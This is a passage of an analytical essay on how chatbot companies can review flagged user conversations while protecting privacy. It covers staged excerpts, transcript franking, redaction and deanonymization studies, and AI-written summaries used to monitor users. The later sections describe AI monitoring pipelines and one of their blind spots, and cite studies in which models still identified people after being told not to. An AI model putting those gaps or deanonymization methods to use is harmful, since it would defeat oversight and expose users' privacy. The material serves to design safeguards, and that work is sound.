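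The excerpt should include the turns that raised the score and any that lowered it, such as "I'd never actually do it". Otherwise the reviewer would see only the case against the user. The excerpt should also show how many turns are missing between those shown.

### What WhatsApp and Messenger forward

Messaging services already send moderators partial conversations, usually after a user reports someone. When a user reports a contact or group on WhatsApp, the company receives the last five messages that the contact or group sent to that user, according to the April 2025 version of WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. It also receives the sender's or group's ID, the time of each message and its type, such as text or video. If the user reports a single message instead, WhatsApp receives only that message, according to *WhatsApp is working on reporting messages on Desktop*, an article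 on WABetaInfo, which tracks new features in the app.

As WhatsApp words the rule, the five messages don't include anything the reporting user wrote. This matters little for spam, but a moderator who sees five angry messages from one side of an argument can't tell what provoked them. In a busy group, the last five messages may not come from the person who prompted the report.

Meta reviews up to 30 of the most recent messages in a reported Messenger conversation, according to its *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. The wording doesn't limit these to one side of the conversation. Thirty messages give more context than five, but both services count back from the report. If someone receives a threat, argues for another forty messages and then reports the conversation, the threat falls outside both limits. A chatbot company's software can usually identify which turn raised the flag,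 so a much shorter excerpt around that turn can be more useful.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*, interviewed 16 users of encrypted messaging services and warned that privacy concerns may discourage people from reporting harassment. People who report a conversation choose to disclose it, but a chatbot user has no such choice when software flags theirs. This is a reason for the company to show the reviewer only an excerpt at first.

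### Proving that an excerpt is genuine

A chatbot company has its own record of the conversation. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices can read the messages, so a moderator has to rely on what a user submits. Message franking lets the moderator check that a reported message is real. Facebook was the first to use it. If Bob sends Alice a message, it works as follows:

1. Bob's app computes a commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about the message but that nobody can later match to a different one. The app sends it with the encrypted message and hides the key that opens the commitment inside the encryption.
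2. The platform can't read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag for the commitment and the sender's identity, and passes everything to Alice.
3. Alice's app decrypts the message and checks it against the commitment. If they don't match, the app rejects the message.
4. If Alice reports the message, her app sends the platform the text, the opening key, the commitment and the tag. The platform checks that the tag is its own and that the commitment matches the text.

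Alice can't invent a message from Bob, and Bob can't send one that she can read but not report. The platform learns nothing about the messages she leaves out. (Facebook's first version had a flaw that let senders get round the second protection.)

Each message is now genuine, but the selection can still mislead. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, give roughly this example. Alice sends a joke, then the news that her grandmother has died, and Bob replies "hilarious" to the joke. If Alice reports only the last two messages, Bob seems to be mocking her loss. Timestamps don't solve this because they don't show whether the news had reached Bob's phone when he replied. In an earlier design by Chen and Fischlin, the users' apps recorded the order themselves, so Bob could read the news, write "hilarious" and make his app record that he had seen only the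 joke.

In transcript franking, the platform records the order of messages. It handles every encrypted message but can't read any of them. It counts how many messages each person has sent and how many their app has received. Whenever someone sends a message, or their app confirms that a valid one has arrived, the platform adds one to the relevant count and issues a tag containing that person's two current counts.

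| Event | Alice (sent, received) | Bob (sent, received) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends the joke | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob's app receives it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Alice sends the news | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bob's app receives it | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Bob sends "hilarious" | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Alice's app receives it | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

To report a message, Alice submits the text with both of its tags, one for sending and one for receipt. If she leaves out the joke, the tag for the news shows that it was the second message she sent, so the moderator knows that one is missing. More generally, if a person's sent counter rises by a and their received counter by b between two reported events, that person sent or received a + b − 1 other messages in between. The tag on Bob's reply, "hilarious", is (1, 2), which shows that his app had received both messages. If he had replied before the news arrived, it would be (1, 1).

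Alice can also report messages she sent, because Bob's app has confirmed that they arrived intact. Ordinary message franking doesn't allow this. She can redact a message by withholding its opening key, so the moderator sees who sent it and where it belongs in the conversation but can't read it. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that a dishonest user's chance of falsifying the order is at most the chance of forging a tag plus the chance of matching a commitment to a different message. Both chances are negligible with standard methods. The system also works in groups, with two counters for each member.

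A moderator can still reach the wrong conclusion. The counters show that a message is missing but not that it was a joke, though Bob can supply it later. They also can't show whether Bob read a message that his app received. He may have been laughing at the joke when the news arrived, and pressed send before noticing the news. A dishonest user's app can also refuse to confirm that it received a message, which stops the sender from reporting that message. The sender's app can detect this and end the conversation, but Namavari and Ristenpart give the sender no way to prove it to a moderator. Cryptography also can't show what the two people said to each other by phone.

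A chatbot company doesn't need the cryptography to excerpt a conversation honestly for its own reviewers. It can still use the numbered gaps and visible redactions, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake seven selected turns for the whole conversation.

### What it takes to open more

With staged access, the reviewer has to give a reason to see more than the excerpt. "Need more context" is a poor reason because it applies to every flag. A better reason includes a question that the unread text might answer and the decision that depends on the answer, such as "Did the user mention a weapon or a date before turn 43? If so, I would consider a referral."

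| Stage | What the reviewer can open | What the reviewer records | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The opening excerpt | A decision, or the question the excerpt leaves open | Nobody |
| Second | The turns most likely to answer the question | The question and the decision that depends on it | Nobody, but a colleague checks a sample afterwards |
| Third | The rest of the chat and, if relevant, other chats and account details | Why the second stage wasn't enough, and what action the reviewer is considering | A second reviewer |
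| Emergency | Whatever could help protect someone in immediate danger | One line at the time and a full explanation afterwards | Nobody in advance, but a senior colleague gets an alert |

The approver should see only the request and the turns already open to the first reviewer. If the approver reads the whole chat to decide whether the reviewer may read it, the user has been exposed to two strangers before anyone has established a need. Reviewers also shouldn't need approval for every extra turn, because a tired approver will soon agree to everything.

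The system should log each turn it displays, who saw it, when, and for what stated reason. It should also log whether the decision changed. Without that last item, the company can tell that its reviewers open many chats, but not whether opening them helps.

The reviewer should stop reading once they have answered the question, or when nothing in the rest of the chat could change what the company does. If a user writes that they have taken an overdose and gives their address, the reviewer can send help without learning why. If the address is missing, the emergency route lets the reviewer look for it without waiting for approval. This access is still logged, and it should apply only to that user and expire when the emergency ends.

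### Hospital exceptions that became routine

Hospitals have long used "break the glass" rules, which in an emergency let staff open records they don't normally have permission to see. According to the American Medical Association, the user typically has to log in again and give a specific reason, and a designated staff member monitors each access.

The rule can fail if people use it every day. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found the overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised themselves to open records. They had opened the records of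 about half of 100,000 patients this way, which is too many cases for anyone to investigate.

Portuguese law allows only certain professionals to see genetic reports. In May 2009, a hospital in Porto began to warn everyone else who tried to open one, but let them continue if they gave a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, found that unauthorised staff made 5,608 attempts by the end of 2012. The staff went ahead in 3,071 cases (55 per cent) and gave up in the other 2,537.

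The warning seems to have stopped almost half of the attempts. But unauthorised staff still made 84 per cent of the accesses that went ahead (3,071 of 3,638), the same share as before the warning existed (842 of 1,001). The warning may still have reduced unnecessary reading, since the number of stored reports had more than doubled, but overriding the rule remained the normal way to see a report. Some of the people who gave up may have tried again, because 93 per cent of them just closed the browser.

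The reasons staff gave were not much use to an auditor. In 40 per cent of the overrides, staff chose the ready-made reason that the matter was urgent. One frequent user chose it for 134 of 137 accesses. Another typed the same sentence 124 times, stating that they had requested the test, which may well have been true every time. Over half of the reasons staff wrote themselves were similar. A doctor who orders a test will usually need the result, so the hospital's list of authorised people probably didn't match how its staff worked.

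A chatbot company could make the same mistake with its excerpt. If reviewers open the next four turns for most threats, and those turns often change the decision, the excerpt should include them from the start so that reviewers don't have to request them each time. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, reports that the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires based its access rules on a qualitative study. A chatbot company could watch its reviewers at work before deciding how long the excerpt should be.

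IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, considers log checks ineffective unless the people who make them have guidelines on what may count as unauthorised access. For chatbot reviews, the guidelines should include examples of good and bad reasons for asking to see more of a conversation. Otherwise the checker can confirm that the reviewer entered a reason but has no basis for questioning it.

### Wiretaps and the duty to stop listening

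American wiretap law deals with a problem closer to that of chat review, because the police may listen to certain conversations but can identify them only by listening. A 1968 statute requires them to "minimize" the interception of other conversations. Federal agencies need Justice Department approval for most wiretap requests before they apply to a court.

The duty to limit listening proved weaker than it sounds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents investigating a drug conspiracy had tapped a telephone for a month and listened to virtually every call, though only 40 per cent of the calls were clearly about drugs. The agent in charge admitted that their only effective step to limit listening was to stop when they found that the tap was on the wrong line.

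The Court nevertheless upheld the wiretap by seven votes to two. It asked whether listening to each call was reasonable given what the agents knew at the time, and ignored whether they had tried to comply. Many of the irrelevant calls were very short, such as wrong numbers, and others were ambiguous until they ended. The Court also accepted that agents may have to hear everything at first to learn which kinds of calls are innocent. Once they know, listening to those kinds of calls may become unreasonable.

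Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that the government had justified the listening after the fact, by reconstructing decisions the agents never made. His objection is a good argument for making reviewers record their reasons before they open more of a conversation, because almost any turn can look relevant to someone who has already read it and has to justify doing so.

Fiatal (1987), an FBI lawyer writing for police in *Minimization Requirements in Electronic Surveillance*, explains that courts generally let officers hear up to the first few minutes of a call to identify the speakers and the subject. If the call seems innocent, officers stop listening but may check back briefly at intervals, in case the innocent talk was a cover. They should record and log these spot checks.

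A reviewer can do the same with a long chat. If several turns are about the user's divorce, the reviewer can skip ahead, open one turn to see whether the subject has changed, and move on if it hasn't. Reviewers have less excuse than the agents in *Scott* for reading everything, because they can return to a stored chat later and can use software to search it for a name or mention of a weapon before reading.

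Fiatal also describes foreign-language calls that officers record because no translator is available. The interpreter who hears the recording later must still avoid the innocent parts, and can prove it by making a second recording of only what they listened to. A log of the turns a reviewer displayed provides the same proof automatically.

### When reviewers open everything or nothing

Some reviewers will open every chat in full, out of caution, curiosity or fear of blame for a missed case. The company can compare how often reviewers who handle similar flags ask to see more, and how often seeing more changes their decisions. A supervisor should talk to a reviewer who opens 90 per cent of chats in full when colleagues open 15 per cent. If all the reviewers open 90 per cent, probably either the excerpt is too short or they have learned that nobody reads the reasons they give for their requests.

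The opposite failure, giving up at the request form, is harder to detect because the log would show only a quick decision and very little of the conversation viewed, which could look like good work. When a doctor in Porto gave up at the warning, a patient's privacy may have benefited, but a chatbot reviewer who gives up and dismisses the flag may have missed a planned attack.

Time targets make this more likely. Suppose the excerpt takes 40 seconds to read, the request takes a minute, and the extra turns take two minutes. A doubtful case then takes 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If the company limits each flag to two minutes, the reviewer can't read the extra turns without breaking the limit. But if reviewers ask for more in 15 per cent of cases, the average is only 67 seconds, so a two-minute target for the average would leave plenty of time. Reviewers also need the option to answer "I can't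 tell from this" and pass the flag to someone else without a penalty.

Even a reviewer who opens more of the conversation may already have made up their mind. The reviewer sees the most alarming sentence first, and someone who has just read a threat may find an ordinary question about a neighbour's working hours threatening too. The company can reduce this risk by showing the turns in their original order and not highlighting the flagged one. It can also have the reviewer write down what would clear the user and what would confirm the danger.

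Having reviewers record a provisional decision at each stage would help the company measure the value of further reading, but it could also make them reluctant to change their minds. I would ask for it only in a sample of cases. For a possible police referral, it would be safer to give the opened chat to a second reader who doesn't know what the first one concluded.

### Sixty turns in three stages

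Suppose a user has a 60-turn chat with an AI about a dispute with a neighbour. In turn 47 the user writes, "If he parks there again I'll put him in hospital", and the software flags it.

At the first stage, the reviewer sees turns 43 to 49. The user wants help with a letter about a parking space and finds the AI's draft too polite. After the threat, the AI urges the user to calm down, and in turn 49 the user replies, "I know where he works, by the way." The reviewer asks whether the user has been violent towards the neighbour before or plans to confront him, and notes that either could justify a referral. If the user had instead replied, "Obviously not literally, just make the letter angrier", the reviewer would probably have dismissed the flag without reading the other 53 turns.

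At the second stage, the system shows turns 50 to 60, because a plan may follow a threat, and turns 9 to 12, which a search for violence found. In turn 11 the user admits pushing the neighbour in the spring. In turn 57 the user asks how late the neighbour's office stays open on Thursdays. The reviewer has now seen 22 of the 60 turns and knows of a past assault, a threat, a place and a possible time. The reviewer asks to read the other 38 before deciding whether to call the police.

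A second reviewer approves the request, and the third stage opens the remaining turns and the account's record of earlier flags, which is empty. Turns 15 to 26 are about the user's divorce. The reviewer reads the first two, checks that turn 21 is on the same subject, and skips to turn 27. In turn 33 the user writes, "The mediator's booked us a room at his work for Thursday evening, and my sister's coming so nobody loses it." The search missed this turn because it doesn't mention violence.

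The meeting explains why the user knows where the neighbour works and why the closing time matters. The reviewer has read 51 of the 60 turns to learn this, and decides not to call the police. Another reviewer might still worry about the push in the spring. But a reviewer who had stopped after the second stage could easily have sent officers to the home of someone preparing for mediation.

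## Hide identity and details that do not bear on the judgment

In the parking dispute, the reviewer read 51 of the 60 turns and never needed the user's name, the neighbour's name or the address of his office. A company can hide such details even in the turns it shows. This protects users' privacy and may improve the reviewer's judgment, because some facts mislead readers. But a company that hides details carelessly can remove the one the reviewer needs to decide the case.

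### What codes, masks and blurs leave exposed

Pseudonymisation replaces the account's name with a code such as "user 4471", and the company keeps the key that links the two. It doesn't change the text of the conversation, so if the user pastes in a letter signed with their full name, the reviewer will still see it. Even if the text doesn't identify the user, the conversation is still personal information when held by a company that can reverse the code.

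Redaction software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and replaces them with black bars or labels. Labels are better, because a reader who sees only bars may not be able to tell who hit whom. In *Blind Justice*, a study of redacted police reports, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) numbered the people involved, so that each person kept the same label, such as "Victim 1", throughout a report.

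Redaction software removes only what it is built to detect. OpenAI's free redaction model, Privacy Filter, covers eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. An affair, a diagnosis or a drug habit fits none of them. The detector that Mireshghallah and colleagues used had the same gap and missed a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

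Users also upload pictures, which a company can blur. If it blurs only the face, a tattoo, a school uniform or the view from a bedroom window may still reveal who the person is.

Cox reported in September 2026 that hundreds of contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily rate ChatGPT's replies to real users and can see whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can still get through. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) describes similar accounts from contractors who said they saw phone numbers and email addresses in users' chats with Meta's AI.

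Project Lily exists to improve the model and is separate from safety review, so the leak doesn't show what safety reviewers see. For safety review, Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has described a plan to send only serious cases to "a small, highly vetted team". The leak does show that a large company with its own redaction software can't guarantee that identifying details are removed from the text its readers see, even when those readers don't need to know who anyone is.

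### How much the software misses

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter finds 98 per cent of the identifiers in a standard set of test documents. When Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran it on 1,067 American police reports in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, 66.6 per cent of the reports still contained at least one name.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted identifiers while Walia and colleagues counted documents, and a single missed name is enough to fail a document. If a filter misses 2 per cent of identifiers at random, a chat containing 30 identifiers has a 45 per cent chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). Real misses are less random, because software that doesn't recognise an unusual name will probably miss it every time. Police reports may also be harder to filter than the test documents. Even so, a company that wants to know what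 its reviewers see should count the chats that still identify someone.

A tool made for the job can do much better. Walia and colleagues' own program, bc2, which gives a general AI model detailed instructions, left a name in 2.1 per cent of the reports. After the researchers studied its mistakes and rewrote the instructions, the share of reports with any detail that bc2 should have removed, including locations, fell from 30.0 to 6.7 per cent. They measured this improvement on the same reports they had studied, so it may be smaller on new ones.

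Software that removes identifying details from chats can miss many of them. Microsoft's widely used Presidio missed identifiers in 201 messages from online maths lessons, including 159 names, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). Some models miss a larger share in long chats, and many of the chats that raise the hardest safety questions are long. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) reports that a small AI model found 54 per cent of the identifiers in tutoring dialogues of under 2,000 characters but only 11 per cent in those of 20,000 or more. The researchers suspect that the model performs poorly when it searches a whole dialogue at once, and they propose having it check one suspicious phrase at a time.

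A slower but more accurate model may be better for masking personal information before review. On real messages from Discord, a chat service, *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) found that one model was 88 per cent accurate but took 15.6 seconds, while another was 79 per cent accurate and took 1.5 seconds. The longer delay would disrupt a live conversation, but it matters little for a chat waiting in a review queue.

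Software also hides too much. In the maths lessons, more than 99 per cent of the "driving licence numbers" that Presidio picked out were not licence numbers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) describes a general-purpose tool that mistook medicines and diagnoses for identifiers in children's cancer notes. The same errors in a self-harm chat could remove the name of a drug and the number of tablets. OpenAI's own demonstration of Privacy Filter masks the date of a product launch, but a reviewer reading a threat needs to see any date it mentions. OpenAI (2026) warns in the filter's documentation that excess redaction can remove context a reviewer needs.

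### Naming someone from what remains

Even after every name is removed, other details can identify a person. Someone who mentions a small town, an unusual job and a recent award may be the only person who fits all three, and AI models with web search can now do the searching needed to identify them.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used off-the-shelf AI tools to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists, from a collection published by Anthropic, to particular published works. Lermen and colleagues, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection. Scientists are easy to identify because they describe their research in interviews and then publish it under their names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in the collection, which also covers other professions, and verified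 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

Nobody knows who gave most of those interviews, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial ones based on real people with public web pages. The five best AI set-ups named the right person in about 47 to 48 per cent of them. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that AI had already solved, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the sample. Masking names therefore offers little protection to someone who is already easy to find. The figure is a poor guide to the risk for the average chatbot user, because everyone in the test had a public profile and the sample left out those whom the models had failed to identify.

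In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave all of them to an AI agent, which correctly named one person. The agent had combined a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the dates of career moves. The logs came from at most twelve people in the researchers' own group, so they don't show how often this would work elsewhere. The clues came from different conversations. If every chat by a user carries the same code, a reviewer who has handled several can combine clues in the same way. It is safer to issue a new code for each case and have the system show whether the account has earlier flags.

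Most reviewers have no reason to track anyone down. Codes and masks work well to keep a reviewer from recognising a neighbour's name, but they work much less well against a reviewer who pastes the chat into a search tool. The company should therefore block web searches and outside AI tools on the screens where reviewers read chats. Telling an AI assistant not to identify people isn't enough. When Wen and Li did this, the models named far fewer people, but in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it.

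Wen and Li also tried swapping identifying details for plausible false ones, which halved the models' average accuracy. Swapping might suit a published dataset, but it is a bad idea in safety review because a reviewer could act on a false detail.

### When background facts mislead

More context often improves judgment, as it does for doctors reading X-rays, but some context pushes people towards an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias. In a small experiment from 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, a fourth couldn't decide, and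 only one still called them a match.

In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features and how clear they are, and only afterwards sees the suspect's print. They may then revise their notes, within limits, but must record what they changed. Anyone who checks the work can see whether the examiner noticed a feature before or after seeing the suspect's print.

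Similarly, the software's danger score, a colleague's verdict, the user's religion or a psychiatric diagnosis can make an ambiguous sentence look worse to a safety reviewer. The reviewer could first read the excerpt without this information and record what the words seem to mean, then open any details that bear on the decision. Those would include the user's past threats, but almost never their religion.

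### Race-blind charging

In a large pilot that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran at one American district attorney's office in 2019 and 2020, software removed mentions of race, names, locations, and hair and eye colour from police reports. A prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded whether they expected to charge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If the final decision differed from the first, they had to explain why.

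The masks worked fairly well. A member of the research team read pairs of redacted reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect, and identified that report about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On an equivalent measure, a statistical model given only the alleged crimes scored 63 per cent, and one given nearly the whole file scored 92.

Redaction made no clear difference to how often prosecutors charged suspects. They charged 57 per cent of suspects whose cases had a redacted review and 52 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the researchers estimated that redaction multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.4. They found no significant effect for any racial group either.

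This null result is hard to interpret. The researchers had already found little sign of racial bias in that office's charging decisions, so there may have been nothing to correct. The margin of error is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction, and prosecutors could skip the redacted review, so the comparison wasn't fully random. In *Race and Class*, Robertson and colleagues randomly varied the suspect's race in invented cases and also found no evidence that it affected prosecutors' decisions. Other studies of real charging decisions have had conflicting results.

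How often the prosecutors changed their minds is more useful for designing safety review.

| First view, from the redacted report | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 187 | 95 |
| Dismiss | 49 | 85 |

They reversed 144 of 416 decisions, or 35 per cent, even though each reversal meant writing an explanation. This eases the worry that reviewers who write down a provisional decision will cling to it. It also means that nobody should act on the redacted version alone when the full file may hold decisive evidence. The table doesn't show how much of the change was due to the hidden details and how much to the photographs, video and later reports.

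Prosecutors were also harsher at first, favouring charges in 68 per cent of cases when they saw the redacted reports but charging in 57 per cent in the end. The researchers suggest that removing personal details may have made the suspects seem less human, that prosecutors may have expected the full file to contain more evidence, or that they may have chosen "charge" when unsure. A company that hides its users' identities should check whether its reviewers become harsher too.

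Better evidence should come soon. The California Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) describes a state law that requires a redacted review before the ordinary one, and bc2 supported at least 119,030 such reviews in 2025. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a plan for a randomised trial, *Blind Justice*, in which they expected about 49,000 cases from five offices and listed loss of empathy as one effect to look for. Walia and colleagues say the trial has finished but give no results.

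They did measure how well race could still be inferred after the redactions the law requires. Given two reports from the same county, one about a white suspect and one about a suspect who wasn't white, a model using all the clues in the text identified which was which 82 per cent of the time. Removing what the law requires reduced this to 70 per cent, and also removing locations and more physical details, as bc2 does, reduced it to 63. A model given little beyond the county and the alleged offences was right 53 per cent of the time, so about a third of the gain over that baseline remained even after bc2's redactions. A chatbot company that masks names to prevent bias should expect dialect, places and habits to reveal some of the same information.

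### Blurring for the reviewer's sake

Hiding details can also protect the reviewer. Content moderators who look at violent or sexual images all day can suffer lasting psychological harm, and two experiments have tested whether altering the images helps.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurred images in a live review operation (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). They measured decision quality, time per decision, and the moderators' feelings on a standard questionnaire. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact. Blurring the images completely was less successful because moderators found them hard to work with.

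In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared six designs with paid online workers, including some that let workers uncover a blurred image. The interactive designs reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate. They are a form of staged access, because a moderator can often recognise a violent scene from its outline and uncover only the part that is in doubt.

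Showing images in grey can hide details that moderators need. Google's reviewers looked for a rash or redness in photographs a father had taken for his son's doctor, and greyscale would have hidden both. Moderators should be able to restore the colour.

Neither experiment involved text, which is most of what a chatbot reviewer reads. A similar design for text would hide a graphic passage behind a short label, such as "description of an injury, six lines", which the reviewer could open if the decision depended on it. Whether this would spare reviewers much distress is unknown. A label can't make a suicidal message less distressing when the reviewer has to read it in full. For such work, shorter shifts and fewer cases may help more than any change to the display.

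### One message, eight details

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My name's Callum Reid, I'm 16 and I'm bipolar. Mr Hartley at Northgate Academy humiliated me again, so on Friday I'm bringing my uncle's shotgun. Don't tell my mum, she's just had a miscarriage."

| Detail | What the reviewer sees first | What would change if it vanished completely |
|---|---|---|
| Callum Reid | *User* | Nothing, until someone has to find him |
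| 16 | *Under 18* | Whether the company might alert a parent |
| Bipolar | *A health condition* | Little, for a threat to someone else |
| Mr Hartley | *Teacher 1* | The threat would lose its target |
| Northgate Academy | *The user's school* | The reviewer wouldn't know that pupils could be in danger |
| Friday | Friday | The urgency |
| His uncle's shotgun | His uncle's shotgun | The means |
| The miscarriage | *A family health matter* | Nothing |

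The reviewer can still see that a child says he will take a gun to school on Friday because of a teacher, which is enough to start a referral. Five of the eight details become broader descriptions that keep what matters to the decision, one becomes only a label, and two have to stay unchanged.

If the software had also masked the gun and the day, the reviewer would see only that the boy was bringing an unnamed object on an unnamed day, which could be a letter of complaint. Suppose the reviewer would then put the chance of real danger at 2 per cent, but at 40 per cent with both details visible. If a missed case is twice as bad as a needless referral, the reviewer should refer when the chance is above 33 per cent, so masking the two details would have changed the decision from referral to dismissal.

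Ordinary redaction software makes nearly the opposite choices. Based on its published categories, Privacy Filter would probably mask both names and might mask the day, but would leave the diagnosis and the miscarriage. Such lists are designed to hide who someone is. A company also needs instructions on which facts to keep for each type of flag, because a diagnosis that could prejudice a reviewer judging a threat may be essential to one judging suicide risk.

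Labels can create false alarms too. If Callum had written "Voldemort" instead of "Mr Hartley", replacing the name with "Person 1" would have made a joke about Harry Potter look like a threat against a real man. The label should say whether the name appears to belong to a private person, a public figure or a fictional character, and the reviewer should be able to see the name behind any single label by giving a reason.

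### Who should hold the key

Someone must be able to identify "user 4471" as Callum Reid. If the reviewer can do this alone at any time, the code protects against little more than accidental recognition. A small separate group, on duty at all hours, should therefore hold the key that links codes to names. This group should be able to see names, contact details and locations, but not the chats.

Correcting the AI or banning an account doesn't require the key. The system can also send an alert to a teenager's linked parent without showing the reviewer either name.

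A police referral does require the user's identity. The reviewer should first record, from the redacted chat, why the danger seems real. The key holder then unmasks the user's identity and the names of the victim and the place, and checks whether the account seems to belong to the person it names, in case a swatter is impersonating them. If the check raises doubts, the reviewer should see the relevant facts before anyone calls the police. If a life is in immediate danger and no key holder answers, the emergency route should let the reviewer unmask the identity without one.

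A reviewer who knows the user would normally hand the case to someone else, but if the user's identity is hidden, the reviewer may not realise whose chat it is. They may recognise a friend's story halfway through, after reading things the friend would never have told them. They should then be able to pass the case on with one click, without having to say who they think it is.

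## Use AI-written summaries without losing the evidence

Even with names masked, the reviewer still has to read the chat. A company could instead have an AI model read it and write a summary, which would take seconds to read and could leave out a divorce or a diagnosis that is irrelevant to the decision. In the parking dispute, one line about Thursday's mediation could have saved the reviewer from reading most of the 51 turns. But the model might have left that line out, and a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing.

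### Clio, which describes groups of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main steps, each with its own privacy protection:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to omit private information.
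2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst might see that thousands of people asked for help with job applications, but would not see any of their chats.

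To test the protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how easily text from 5,000 conversations could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations were identifying, compared with 1.5 per cent of the first-step summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The scale measured only identification, so a description of someone's affair would have passed if it didn't reveal who the person was.

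*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that a deliberate attack can still extract personal details despite layered protections like these. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from a set of real cluster descriptions and failed.

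Raters compared 200 conversations with their first-step summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. For the half of the conversations that had triggered Anthropic's safety software, the figure was 98 per cent. Most of the errors came from long chats on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. These omissions are worrying for a safety reviewer because the missing requests may explain the alarming one.

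Clio also sorted 94 per cent of about 19,500 artificial chats into the right broad category, but only 84 per cent of a similar set about harmful subjects. These tests show how well Claude identifies a topic. Anthropic warns against citing them for clusters that describe a user's emotional state or the AI's behaviour, which the original study didn't validate. Mistakes in those clusters are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains. (Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.)

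When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual chat broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts before banning them, and Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automated action based on clusters alone. Clio can help staff decide where to look, but because it finds patterns across many conversations, it is likely to miss one person planning an attack.

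### Summaries of one user's activity

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a method closer to a reviewer's work. Anthropic developed it for the October 2024 launch of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding advertisers with thousands of fake clicks, and a single request doesn't show which.

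A model first summarizes what the user wanted and what happened in each interaction, using a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) even when the interaction is as long as a book. It then reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report describes possible harms, rates their severity and cites the interactions that best illustrate them.

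A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful check because the model picks the citations to support its own account. But in the process Sumers and colleagues describe, the reviewer opens none of the interactions if the report looks harmless, so a report that wrongly clears someone would go unnoticed.

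Anthropic's staff judged 96 per cent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98 per cent complete enough, counting those with minor faults. At that rate, a report built from 100 summaries would include about four that aren't accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice but give no comparable figure. Computer use may also be easier to summarise than a conversation about someone's feelings, because much of it consists of actions.

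Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a summary of one user's activity can be as private as the activity.

### OpenAI's AI judges and safety summaries

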